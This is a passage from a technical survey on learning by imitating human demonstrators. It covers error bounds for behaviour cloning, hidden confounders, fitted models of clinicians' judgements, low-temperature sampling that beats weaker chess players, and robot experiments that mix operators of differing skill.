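The policy still picks a pianist at random on the first note. After that, the earlier fingers show which pianist it is following, so it plays that pianist's next finger with probability 1. Each pianist's complete fingering has probability $1/2 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 = 1/2$, so the policy always produces a coherent fingering. The log-loss of a fingering falls from $4\log 2 \approx 2.8$ to $\log 2 \approx 0.7$, so cloning will find this policy if it is among the candidates.

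Remembering only the previous finger may not be enough. If the two pianists used the same finger on the third note, that finger would not identify which pianist the policy was following, and the policy would switch to the other pianist on the fourth note half the time. Real pianists agree on most notes, so this would happen often. *Behavior Transformers* conditions on a window of past observations for a similar reason. Language models avoid the problem more thoroughly because the probability of each token depends on all the text before it.

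A policy with access to the full history can reproduce the mixture of whole demonstrations. Its value is then the average of the demonstrators' values, as in the one-step case.

### Errors that build up over a long task

With limited data, a copy also makes mistakes of its own, and in a long task an early one can spoil what follows. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, describe the worst case. Suppose a task has $H$ steps worth one point each, and the copy departs from the expert with probability $q$ at each step. After its first mistake it is lost and earns nothing more. The points it loses on average are

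$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} (H-t+1)\,q(1-q)^{t-1} \;\le\; \min(H,\; qH^2).$$

With $q = 0.001$, the copy loses about 0.05 points in a task of 10 steps and 4.9 points in a task of 100. The loss grows about ninetyfold when the task is ten times as long, which is known as the compounding-error problem.

Rajaraman and colleagues then ask how many demonstrations a learner needs. For a task with $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible situations and $N$ demonstrations by an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation and step, the expected loss of a behaviour clone is of order

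$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|H^2}{N}.$$

No method can improve on this in every task, even if the learner can query the expert while it practises. The difficulty comes from situations that the data never cover, where the learner has no information about what the expert would do or where each action would lead.

If the learner knows in advance where each action leads, for example from an accurate simulator, another of their methods reduces the $H^2$ to at most $H^{3/2}$.

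Foster and colleagues reach a more favourable bound for policies that use one set of parameters at every step, as neural networks usually do. If the expert is not random and the set $\Pi$ of candidate policies includes the expert's own, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss of a log-loss clone is at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $R$ is the largest total reward for one run. The number of steps does not appear. If every step is worth up to one point, then $R = H$ and the bound grows in proportion to $H$ instead of $H^2$.

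The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. The two runs are identical until the copy first departs from the expert, so the chance of a departure during a run is the same whether the copy or the expert is acting. The learner can therefore estimate this chance from the expert's data. A run with a departure loses at most $R$.

This is consistent with Rajaraman and colleagues, who allow a separate rule for each step. The number of candidate policies then grows exponentially with the number of steps, so $\log|\Pi|$ is proportional to $H$ and the $H^2$ dependence returns.

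### Experts who act at random

A group of demonstrators who disagree looks to the learner like one expert who acts at random. For a random expert, the bound of Foster and colleagues has a second term. Leaving out constants, logarithms of $n$ and the dependence on $\delta$, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}} + \frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

The quantity $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect the total reward. It is the sum, over all steps, of the average squared change in expected total reward when the expert chooses an action.

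When the first term dominates, the square root means that halving the loss takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this slower rate in general, even if it can query the expert.

However, $\sigma^2$ is zero if all the actions the expert might take in a situation are equally good. The slower rate therefore comes from execution errors that reduce the reward, not from acceptable variation. Acceptable variation still makes learning harder, because $\Pi$ must be large enough to describe how people vary.

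Rajaraman and colleagues' bound, which concerns the average over many possible datasets, grows only by a factor of $\log N$ when the expert is random, so randomness seems to matter little on average. Their clone copies the observed frequencies, so if drivers in a given situation turned left seven times and right three times, it turns left 70% of the time. Suppose a task has only one situation, and the demonstrator acts correctly 60% of the time. Clones trained on 100 examples will mostly be correct between 55% and 65% of the time, but they will be correct 60% of the time on average because the good and bad datasets cancel out. Someone with a single dataset can't rely on this cancellation, and Foster and colleagues show that the faster rate fails with at least a constant probability.

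Asking the expert questions can still help in particular tasks. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is random in a complicated way, but the second step lets the learner recover from a bad start. A clone must learn the complicated first step from its data, while a learner that can question the expert only needs to learn how to recover, which takes very few attempts. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it shows that imitating everything an expert does can be much harder than doing the task well.

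### Correct demonstrations and a wrong copy

The bounds above contain $\log|\Pi|$, so they are useful only if a fairly small set of policies includes the demonstrator. Joshi and colleagues point out that, for questions with many correct written answers, this set would have to describe how particular people choose a method, phrase each sentence and place commas. They instead restrict the reward, assuming that the learner has a finite list $\mathcal{R}$ of possible marking schemes, one of which is right, and they allow the demonstrator to be anyone.

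Under that assumption, maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising log-loss, can fail even if every demonstration is correct. In their first counterexample, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. One marking scheme accepts only 0, and the other accepts both. The first scheme is true, so a demonstrator who is always correct always answers 0.

The learner considers every policy that would always be correct under one of the schemes. On questions in the training data, the most likely policy answers 0. On new questions, a policy that answers 1 fits the data equally well, because the demonstrations do not rule out the second scheme, which accepts both answers. If nearly all the test questions are new, such a policy is almost always wrong.

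This failure depends on how the learner breaks a tie. A policy that answers 0 everywhere fits equally well, and most people would choose it. Joshi and colleagues therefore prove a second result without a tie. In it, the learner considers only one policy for each scheme, which picks at random among all the answers the scheme accepts.

For example, suppose a question has twenty possible answers. Eleven are correct under scheme A, ten under scheme B, and only one under both. Scheme A is the true one, and the demonstrator always gives the shared answer. A policy that picks uniformly among A's answers gives the shared one with probability 1/11, and the same kind of policy for B gives it with probability 1/10. Maximum likelihood therefore chooses B, and each extra demonstration strengthens that choice. The learned policy then picks at random among B's ten answers and is right 10% of the time.

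These examples are consistent with the result that cloning recovers the mixture. In the first, the learner never has enough data on each question. In the second, the candidate policies do not include the demonstrator, who has a favourite answer instead of choosing evenly, as human writers do too. But repeating the demonstrated answer would have worked in both examples, and neither shows how often a fine-tuned language model fails in this way.

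The problem is difficult because the demonstrations never include a wrong answer marked as wrong. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) calls this setting one-correct-label feedback and contrasts it with settings where the learner sees every correct answer, or submits an answer and finds out whether it is correct. The demonstrator may show the same correct answer every time, so the data may not reveal that others exist.

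### Learning from marking schemes

The alternative that Joshi and colleagues propose keeps a weight for each marking scheme, starting at 1. For each question in the training data, the learner does the following:

1. It adds up the weights of the schemes that accept each possible answer, and gives the answer with the largest total.
2. It sees the demonstrator's answer, but not whether its own was correct.
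3. It sets the weight of every scheme that rejects the demonstrator's answer to 0.
4. It doubles the weight of every scheme that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects its own, and leaves the other weights alone.

In both counterexamples, the learner gives the right answer at once, since it chooses the answer that both schemes accept.

Step 4 is what makes the method fast. When the learner's answer is wrong, the true scheme rejects it and accepts the demonstrator's, so the true scheme's weight doubles. The total weight never grows, because the schemes that accept only the learner's answer weigh at least as much as those that accept only the demonstrator's. The weight removed in step 3 therefore covers the weight added in step 4. After $M$ mistakes the true scheme has weight $2^M$, which cannot exceed the starting total of $|\mathcal{R}|$, so

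$$M \le \log_2|\mathcal{R}|.$$

With a million schemes, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it answers. If it instead uses a simple vote among the schemes still consistent with the data, without the doubling, it can make a number of mistakes proportional to $|\mathcal{R}|$.

To turn this into a policy for new questions, the learner goes through the $m$ demonstrations once and saves its weights at each step. It then answers each new question with a randomly chosen set of saved weights. If every demonstration is correct, the expected error rate falls in proportion to $\log|\mathcal{R}|/m$. For imperfect demonstrators, a gentler version raises and lowers weights without setting any to zero. If the demonstrator falls short of the best possible value by $\Delta$, the learner's value is below the demonstrator's by at most about

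$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta\log|\mathcal{R}|}{m}} + \frac{\log|\mathcal{R}|}{m}.$$

When demonstrators are always correct, assuming a short list of possible marking schemes is weaker than assuming a short list of possible demonstrators. Each demonstrator defines a scheme that accepts any answer that person might give, so the list of schemes need be no longer than the list of demonstrators. A short list of schemes does not imply a short list of demonstrators, because infinitely many demonstrators can satisfy one scheme. If every answer is correct, for example, a learner needs no data to do well, but no amount of data lets it match a particular demonstrator's habits on questions it has not seen.

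The method is not yet a practical replacement for supervised fine-tuning. A direct implementation has to store a weight for every scheme, and there are up to $2^{32N}$ schemes if a neural network with $N$ 32-bit parameters does the marking. Even the mistake bound is then as high as $32N$, or 32 billion for a network with a billion parameters. Joshi and colleagues leave open which schemes to use for a language model and whether an approximate version would do better than ordinary fine-tuning.

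### Returning more than one answer

Learning from imperfect demonstrators becomes much easier if the learner may return several answers and only the best one counts, a score called pass@k, where $k$ is the number of answers. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) compares the best of the learner's $k$ answers with the demonstrator's single answer. It also assumes a known, finite list of marking schemes, but the demonstrator can be arbitrarily bad.

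A learner that gives one answer can need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's value. If it can give $k \geq 2$ answers, on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ examples is enough.

Their explanation uses one question with two possible answers, $a$ and $b$, one of which is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct answer with probability $1/2 + 2\varepsilon$, which is 52% when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A learner that guesses is right 50% of the time, but it must be right at least 51% of the time to come within 0.01 of the demonstrator, so it has to find out which answer the demonstrator favours.

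After 100 examples, the expected split is 52 to 48, but chance typically moves each count by about 5. After 10,000 examples, the expected split is 5,200 to 4,800, and chance typically moves each count by about 50. Ignoring constants, the slower rate requires $1/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$ examples, while the faster one requires $1/0.01 = 100$.

In this tiny case, a learner that can give two answers needs no examples, because it can return both $a$ and $b$. The figure of 100 applies to harder tasks with many questions and answers, where the learner has to discover which possibilities matter. A possibility that comes up 1% of the time appears about once in 100 examples.

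The algorithm chooses its first answer as Joshi and colleagues' learner does, then chooses each further answer to satisfy the greatest total weight of schemes that the earlier answers did not satisfy. After seeing the demonstration, it raises the weight of schemes that only the demonstrator satisfied and lowers the weight of schemes that only the learner satisfied. No weight reaches zero, so a bad demonstration cannot eliminate the true scheme.

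Raising $k$ above 2 helps less. The part of the requirement that depends on the number of schemes is proportional to $1/\log k$, so going from 2 answers to 16 divides it by four. This further benefit can disappear if the learner must do well under every scheme on the list at once, but the gain from going from one answer to two remains.

Someone must still choose between the answers. A programmer can run two candidate programs against a set of tests, and a proof checker can reject a faulty proof. But a patient who receives two opposite recommendations is no better able to tell which is right than a learner limited to one answer, and choosing at random brings the success rate back to 50%. Chakraborty and Ma do not analyse how much of the advantage remains when the choice is imperfect.

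### Hidden information and misleading cues

All of these results assume that the reward depends only on the recorded situation and the answer. If the demonstrators saw something relevant that the record leaves out, a copy can do worse than they did on average, even with unlimited data.

In the earlier example of traffic filmed by drones, suppose the unrecorded brake light is on in 30% of cases and the driver correctly brakes exactly when it is. The clone learns to brake 30% of the time, whether or not the light is on. It is right with probability

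$$0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.58.$$

Never braking would be right 70% of the time, though it would be dangerous if missed braking is worse than needless braking. The clone's accuracy would stay at 58% even with more footage.

In practice, a network will use whatever recorded cue best predicts the missing one, and that cue may stop working when the network acts on its own. The demonstrator's previous action is a common example. Suppose a dataset records a car ten times a second, and the driver starts or stops braking once every five seconds on average. A policy that repeats the last action is right on 98% of records, but it never starts braking. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) added misleading inputs of this kind, and all the standard methods failed.

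Seeing earlier actions helps a policy stick to one way of doing the task, as with the two pianists, but the policy may also learn to rely on those actions instead of on what caused the expert to act. Because of this, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) found, giving a clone more information can make it perform worse.

A policy can learn to rely on a misleading cue even when the demonstrations also record the right one. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to make coffee with a cup that always stands next to a bowl. If the distance between the two never changes, a policy that locates the cup from the bowl's position has the same loss as one that locates the cup directly. Even a thousand more demonstrations with the same spacing would not distinguish the two policies, but a few with the bowl moved would.

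More data therefore help only if they break the correlation between the cues. De Haan and colleagues do this by letting the copy act and observing the result, or by asking the expert about chosen situations. Neither method can supply a missing cue.

Zhang and colleagues provide a test for whether imitation can succeed despite missing information. The test uses a causal diagram of what influences the demonstrator, the action and the outcome. It gives a complete answer for what the diagram alone can establish, but when the test fails, the frequencies in the data can sometimes still make imitation possible. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* extends the test to tasks with several steps. However, drawing the diagram requires knowing what the demonstrators may have been responding to.

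### How well human data fit the assumptions

The theorems differ in what they require of the demonstrators:

| Result | Demonstrators | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Copy earns the demonstrators' average | Each answers a random share of the items | Unlimited data; the candidates include the mixture |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | Act only on the current situation and step | A finite, fairly small set of situations |
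| Foster and colleagues | Follow a policy among the candidates | Independent demonstrations |
| Joshi and colleagues, faster rate | Always give a best answer | The true marking scheme is on a known, finite list |
| Chakraborty and Ma | Any quality | The same kind of list; only the best of $k$ answers counts |

Human demonstrators sometimes make mistakes. If 1% of demonstrations are wrong, a set of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. One error is enough to break the simple version of Joshi and colleagues' learner, which permanently discards the true marking scheme as soon as a demonstration conflicts with it. Human data would therefore require the gentler version, which has a slower rate when returning a single answer.

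It is also hard to know whether the candidate policies include the demonstrators' own. Foster and colleagues guarantee this in their experiments by using neural networks as experts and giving each copy the same architecture, which nobody can do for human demonstrators. Foster and colleagues' theory allows for a mismatch, but the resulting loss depends on how one measures the mismatch. If the best candidate disagrees with the expert on a given share of steps, the loss can still grow with the length of the task.

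Using a list of marking schemes avoids the need to describe people's habits, but it assumes that one scheme on the list is right. This assumption is reasonable for arithmetic or for programs with thorough tests, but less so for medical advice, where Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians often disagree about whether an answer is good enough. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) shows that when no scheme on the list fits the data perfectly, results that assume a perfect fit no longer indicate how well a learner can do.

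Assuming that answers are independent is a problem whenever a few people write most of the data. Ten thousand answers from ten writers provide a lot of information about those ten, but much less about how an eleventh would answer. Joshi and colleagues' result for always-correct demonstrators needs an unusually weak assumption, which is that the questions are independent. The same person can write every answer, and can even choose each one based on the earlier ones, as long as all of them are correct.

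## Comparisons of fitted models with the people they copy

A model that imitates a person can do better than that person if it leaves out their slips. If it instead reproduces its demonstrators' answers at the frequencies it learned, slips included, it can at best equal them on average. By the 1960s, psychologists were testing whether models could outperform the experts they copied by scoring both on the same cases.

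### Formulas fitted to clinicians' judgements

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed ratings by 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. The psychologists rated 861 patients from least to most psychotic. They saw only each patient's scores on 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Each patient already had a clear diagnosis from a hospital or clinic, so Goldberg could check the ratings against the diagnoses.

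For each clinician he fitted a formula

$$\hat{Y} = b_0 + b_1X_1 + \dots + b_{11}X_{11},$$

where the $X$s are the patient's scores and the weights $b$ bring the output as close as possible to that clinician's ratings. The true diagnoses played no part in the fitting. Psychologists call this method judgemental bootstrapping. It amounts to behaviour cloning with a very small set of candidate policies.

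Goldberg measured accuracy by the correlation with the diagnosis, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. The average clinician scored 0.28 and the average formula 0.31. Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the clinician they were fitted to. The advantage was small, but it mostly held for new patients. Formulas fitted to only 86 profiles still beat their clinicians on the remaining 775 in 72% of comparisons.

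The formula has an advantage over the clinician because it is consistent. If a clinician would rate the same profile 7 on a good day and 5 on a tired one, the formula gives about 6 every time. Averaging works here because a rating between 5 and 7 is sensible. It failed when drivers passed an obstacle on either side, because the average route hit the obstacle.

The formula also loses any skill the clinician has in reading combinations of scores that a weighted sum cannot express. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects:

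$$r_{\text{clinician}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{formula}} = G R_e.$$

Here $R_s$ is the correlation between the clinician's ratings and the formula fitted to them, $R_e$ is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum, and $G$ is the correlation between the fitted formula and the best weighted sum. $C$ measures how strongly the clinician's departures from the fitted formula correlate with the part of the outcome that the best weighted sum does not predict.

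For the average clinician, $G = 0.68$, $R_e = 0.46$, $R_s = 0.77$ and $C = 0.08$. The formula's accuracy is $0.68 \times 0.46 = 0.31$. Multiplying by $R_s$ lowers this to 0.24, and the term with $C$ adds back about 0.05. The clinicians' departures from their own formulas therefore contained some insight, but overall they made the judgments slightly less accurate.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians gave an accuracy of 0.35, better than the typical formula. A formula fitted to those averaged ratings was no more accurate (0.33). This makes sense if formulas work mainly by removing random variation, since averaging had already removed most of it.

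### Later reviews of bootstrapping

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected results for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgements. Mean accuracy was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for the formulas fitted to their judgements. This gap may be too large, because the calculation uses the same cases that produced the formulas, and Karelaia and Hogarth say that only new cases can really test a formula. These figures come from a working paper, and the published version (2008) covers 249 tasks.

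They found that formulas had a larger advantage when outcomes were more predictable and when judges were less consistent or less experienced. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, looked only at realistic tasks in which judges received no feedback. They also found that formulas were more accurate overall, but they found no clear evidence that the judge's expertise made a difference.

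Results vary widely between studies. When psychology students predicted first-year grades in graduate school, the formulas' correlation with the actual grades was 0.17 higher than the students'. When clinicians estimated IQ from inkblot tests, the formulas' correlation was 0.14 to 0.17 lower than the clinicians'. The inkblot study had only 30 cases, but its clinicians may have been using patterns that a weighted sum missed.

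Dawes (1972) argued in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that even linear formulas with random weights can beat real judges, as long as each weight has the right sign. If so, part of the formulas' success comes from combining the evidence consistently rather than from the expert's particular rule. The expert's rule still mattered in Goldberg's data, where the formula fitted to the best clinician scored about 0.42 and the one fitted to the worst scored about 0.16.

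### Low-temperature sampling as a vote

A formula that outputs a number can average out inconsistency in the data it is fitted to. A generative model, which produces text or chess moves, has to choose one answer from many, so its equivalent of averaging is to choose the most probable answer. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this lets a model score higher than the best single demonstrator it copies, a result they call transcendence.

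Their theorem assumes unlimited data and a randomly chosen demonstrator for each item. Sampling from the learned probabilities then earns only the demonstrators' average, so to beat the best of them the copy has to change the probabilities. The usual way is to sample at a temperature $\tau$ below 1:

$$\pi_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}}.$$

Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling at a temperature of $\tau = 1$ leaves these probabilities unchanged. At $\tau = 0.5$ they become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and at $\tau = 0.1$ the first answer has a probability above 0.99. The most probable answer is the one that demonstrators give most often, so sampling at a very low temperature works like a vote among them.

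Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling beats the best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always choosing the most probable answer also beats that demonstrator. The quality of the most probable answer depends on the demonstrators.

One favourable case is a single expert who usually answers correctly but sometimes picks at random. The random picks are spread over all the answers, so the correct one remains the most common. Another case is a group of specialists. Suppose three tutors each know a different one of three subjects and guess among four options in the other two. Each tutor scores 50% overall. Across the group, the right answer to any question has probability $(1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5$ and each wrong one has 0.17. A model fitted to all three tutors also scores 50% if it samples from these probabilities, but it scores 100% if it always picks the most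 probable answer.

### Chess models trained on weaker players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on chess games that people played on lichess.org in 2023. They removed the games of players rated above a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500 points on Glicko-2, a scale based on players' results. Each network had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the text of the game record, without access to a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

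Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strength settings. The researchers had first rated Stockfish on the same website by playing it against the Maia bots, which are networks trained to imitate people in narrow rating bands.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with rating caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They passed their caps only at low temperatures, as the theorem predicts. The gain for the network capped at 1000 was large, since by the standard formula for chess ratings, a player 450 points stronger than an opponent should take more than 90% of the points.

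The improvement came from fairly small changes in how the network played. In 100 games by the weakest network against the weakest Stockfish, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, from 37.8% to 40.0%. The network chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Most of the improvement came in a few positions, some of which gained over 5 percentage points. This fits the way weaker players often lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different positions, a vote among them removes many of the blunders.

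The vote is indirect because most positions after about the fifteenth move occur only once in the data, so the network has to predict what players would do there from similar positions.

The network with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players differ less from one another, which leaves less for a vote to correct. The moves in this network's training data were indeed less varied, in positions common enough to compare. But the other two networks also stopped at about 1500, so that may be the limit for a network of that size without being given the board position. Training a larger network on the same games would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

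### Experts who know different things

Researchers cannot control how much human players' errors overlap, so Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used simulated experts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They built a large network of facts about fictional people and places, gave each expert a partly wrong version of it, and trained GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs the experts generated.

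In the first experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had a random wrong answer for each of the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always took the most probable next token. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. On a typical question, about 20 experts agree on the right answer and the other 80 are spread over many wrong ones, so the right answer can be the most probable even though most experts get it wrong.

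Real people often share misconceptions, which can reverse this result. Suppose that in each subject, the two tutors who don't know it give the same wrong answer instead of guessing. Each tutor now scores 33%. The wrong answer gets two votes out of three on every question, so the copy that always follows the vote scores 0%.

The vote becomes accurate again if people write mostly about what they know. If the tutor who knows a subject writes three times as much about it as each of the others, the right answer makes up 60% of the data. Sampling then scores 60%, and taking the most probable answer scores 100%. Even the sampling copy beats every tutor, because the theorem's assumption that the demonstrator is chosen at random no longer holds.

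Abreu and colleagues found the same effect in simulation. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, and accuracy rose as experts kept more closely to their own areas. However, the simulation's assumptions favoured this result. Even in the setting where experts kept least closely to their own areas, they were five times as likely to write down a fact from an area they knew completely as one from an area they knew nothing about.

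A fitted model can sometimes also answer questions that none of its demonstrators could. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where that author was born. Neither can say where the book's author was born, but a model trained on both might. Abreu and colleagues tested this with a larger model and measured 34% accuracy, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model named the connecting person or place before answering. All the facts in the experiment were correct, so it tested how well the model combined knowledge but not how well it handled errors.

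### Answers too long for a vote

Many chess players may choose the same move in the same position, but two people hardly ever write the same essay. If 98 people each solve a problem correctly in their own words and two people write only "No solution exists", the most common text is the wrong answer.

Greedy decoding, in which a language model takes the most probable token at each step, does not always produce the most probable answer. If 60% of answers begin with "The" and split evenly into ten versions, while the other 40% are just the word "Yes", greedy decoding starts with "The" and produces an answer with a probability of only 6%.

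When a model's long answer leads to a short result, a developer can sample many answers and take a vote on the result. For example, a hundred solutions to an arithmetic problem may all be worded differently, but 70 may end in the same number. Abreu and colleagues cite studies in which majority voting improved a model's performance. Voting works less well for an essay or a treatment plan, because someone first has to decide which answers count as the same.

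Zhang and colleagues tested low temperatures on language models, using questions that call for a short answer from a Wikipedia passage. Models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters did better at lower temperatures. The researchers did not score the people whose writing trained the models, so the results are evidence that low temperatures reduce errors, but not that the models beat their demonstrators.

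### Independent and shared errors

Even with short answers, a vote can make some errors permanent. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and equally skilled experts are right 75% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 25% of the time on the rest.

| | Four-fifths of questions | Remaining fifth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert | 75% | 25% | 65% |
| Copy that samples | 75% | 25% | 65% |
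| Copy that takes the most probable answer | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The last copy beats every expert by 15 percentage points, but it gets every question in the remaining fifth of the test wrong, while the experts get a quarter of those right. If such questions made up more than half of the test, the copy would score lower than the experts.

Adding experts makes a majority vote less accurate on the harder questions. If three experts answer independently, the majority is right 84% of the time on the easier questions and 16% on the harder ones. As the number of experts grows, these figures approach 100% and 0%. The vote fails on the harder questions because the errors all fall on the same wrong answer. If the errors were spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each would get 7.5% of the votes and the right answer would win with 25%.

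The low-temperature copy also hides disagreement among the experts. Someone who asks several experts a hard question, or asks the sampling copy several times, will usually get different answers and may suspect a problem. The low-temperature copy gives the same answer each time, right or wrong.

Sometimes the minority is right because it saw something missing from the record. In the earlier drone example, where drivers braked in only 30% of cases, a copy that always takes the most probable action would never brake.

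Goldberg's clinicians show that real experts can share substantial errors. The formula fitted to their averaged ratings scored 0.33, while a simple formula based on actual diagnoses, which added three of the scales and subtracted two, scored 0.44. Averaging had removed most of the individual clinicians' quirks, so the gap comes mainly from how the group weighed the scores. Goldberg quotes a warning from 1965 that a model of several judges will keep any misconception they share.

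Zhang and colleagues say their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. Sampling at a low temperature removes mistakes that only a few chess players make, but if most players make the same mistake in a position, the model will regularly make it too.

These comparisons also set a fairly low bar because they score the copy against individuals. In the example with two answers per question, a large panel of the same experts would score 80% by voting, the same as the copy. In Goldberg's study, the clinicians' averaged ratings did better than the typical formula. A copy that beats each of its demonstrators may only be recovering what they already knew as a group, which is still useful when assembling a panel for every question would be too expensive.

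To correct an error that most demonstrators share, a developer usually needs information beyond their answers, such as a reward for answers that someone has checked.

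## Controlled experiments that mix, filter and weight demonstrators

The chess networks and the clinicians' formulas show how well an imitator can perform when the group of people it imitates is fixed. A developer can often choose the demonstrations too, by recording only the best person, leaving some demonstrations out or giving some more weight. Robotics researchers have tested these choices most directly, because it is easy to judge whether a robot has completed a task such as fitting a part. They can keep the task fixed, change the demonstrators and count the successes.

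### One operator against six

Much of this work builds on an experiment called robomimic, in which people controlled robot arms remotely. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment. For each task, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations. A second set contains 300 demonstrations, 50 from each of six operators: two experienced ("better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse").

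In the Square task, a simulated arm has to pick up a square nut and fit it over a rod. The table compares a plain behaviour clone, whose only input is the current positions of the arm and the nut, with a clone that also has a memory of recent steps.

| Demonstrations of Square | Plain clone | Clone with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 by the worse pair | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 by the adequate pair | 27.3% | 45.3% |
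| 100 by the better pair | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 200 by the worse and adequate pairs | 28.7% | 55.3% |
| 200 by the worse and better pairs | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| 200 by the adequate and better pairs | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| 300 by all six | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| 200 by the single operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |

These success rates are somewhat inflated because Mandlekar and colleagues reported each network's best result from repeated tests during training. Each test consisted of 50 attempts, and they averaged the best results over three training runs.

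Adding the worse pair's demonstrations to the better pair's doubled the data but lowered the plain clone's success rate by 12 percentage points. The clone with memory improved by 7 points. That gain is uncertain, because the three runs varied by several points and the same addition lowered success from 60.0% to 57.3% when the robot worked from camera images. The safer conclusion is that memory removed most of the harm.

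Memory probably helps the robot keep to one way of doing the task when operators do it differently, but it also helps when there is only one operator. On Transport, a longer task in which two arms pass a hammer between them, memory raised success from 17.3% to 71.3% with the single operator's data.

Another comparison isolates the mean-action problem. The standard clone with memory can give several actions high probability in the same situation. When Mandlekar and colleagues made it predict a single action, success on Square fell by 2 points with the single operator's data and by 20 points with the data from all six. On Transport it fell by 2 and 38 points respectively. The ability to represent several actions therefore mattered much more for the group's demonstrations than for one person's. With camera images, the pattern held on Square but disappeared on Transport.

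More demonstrations partly made up for mixing operators. On Square, the clone with memory reached 67.3% success with 100 demonstrations from the single operator, 60.7% with 150 from the six operators, and 78.0% with all 300 of theirs. On Transport, 100 demonstrations from the single operator also gave better results than 150 from the group. These comparisons can't separate the effects of skill and consistency, because the single operator was more experienced than most of the six.

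### Lower loss and worse performance

Robomimic also tests whether policies that match the demonstrator more closely perform better. Mandlekar and colleagues set aside 30% of the single operator's demonstrations of Square and measured how well each version of the network predicted them. The version with the lowest loss on these demonstrations succeeded in 2.7% of attempts, while the most successful version succeeded in 80.7%. On Transport, the figures were 0.7% and 64.0%.

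The network's loss on held-out actions was lowest early in training, then rose while its success rate kept improving. One plausible reason is that log-loss heavily penalises a confident prediction that is slightly off, whereas an arm that moves a few millimetres differently from the operator can still pick up the nut. A developer who chose the network by its match to held-out demonstrations, as is normal in supervised learning, would have selected an early version with little of the ability it later gained.

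### Adding one person at a time

Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, used the robomimic recordings for a finer comparison. They trained a policy on 50 of the single operator's demonstrations of the Square task, then added 50 more from one person and retrained it. They report that one of the two "better" operators was the same person who had recorded the first 50.

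| Source of the 50 added demonstrations | Success with all of them | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | |
| The same operator | 54.3% | 61.0% |
| The other "better" operator | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| One adequate operator | 37.3% | 42.7% |
| The other adequate operator | 27.3% | 37.3% |

Fifty more demonstrations from the same person added 15.6 points, while fifty from another experienced operator added 1.6. Since both operators were in the top group, much of that gap probably comes from style rather than skill. In a similar task with a round nut, one operator reached across the table and then down, while another reached down and then across. Either order works, but a policy trained mostly on one and a little on the other can follow the first for most of the movement and then switch abruptly to the second.

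The filter behind the last column measures how far a new action departs from what the existing policy would do. Gandhi and colleagues train five copies of the policy. If the copies' predictions for a situation are close together, they count the situation as familiar, and the compatibility of a recorded action $y$ in situation $x$ is

$$M(x,y) = 1 - \min\left(\frac{(\hat{y}(x) - y)^2}{\lambda},\, 1\right),$$

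where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the policy's own prediction and $\lambda$ is a tolerance. If the copies disagree, the situation is new and $M$ is 1, so the filter accepts anything. It therefore rejects unexpected actions only where the policy already has a settled way of acting.

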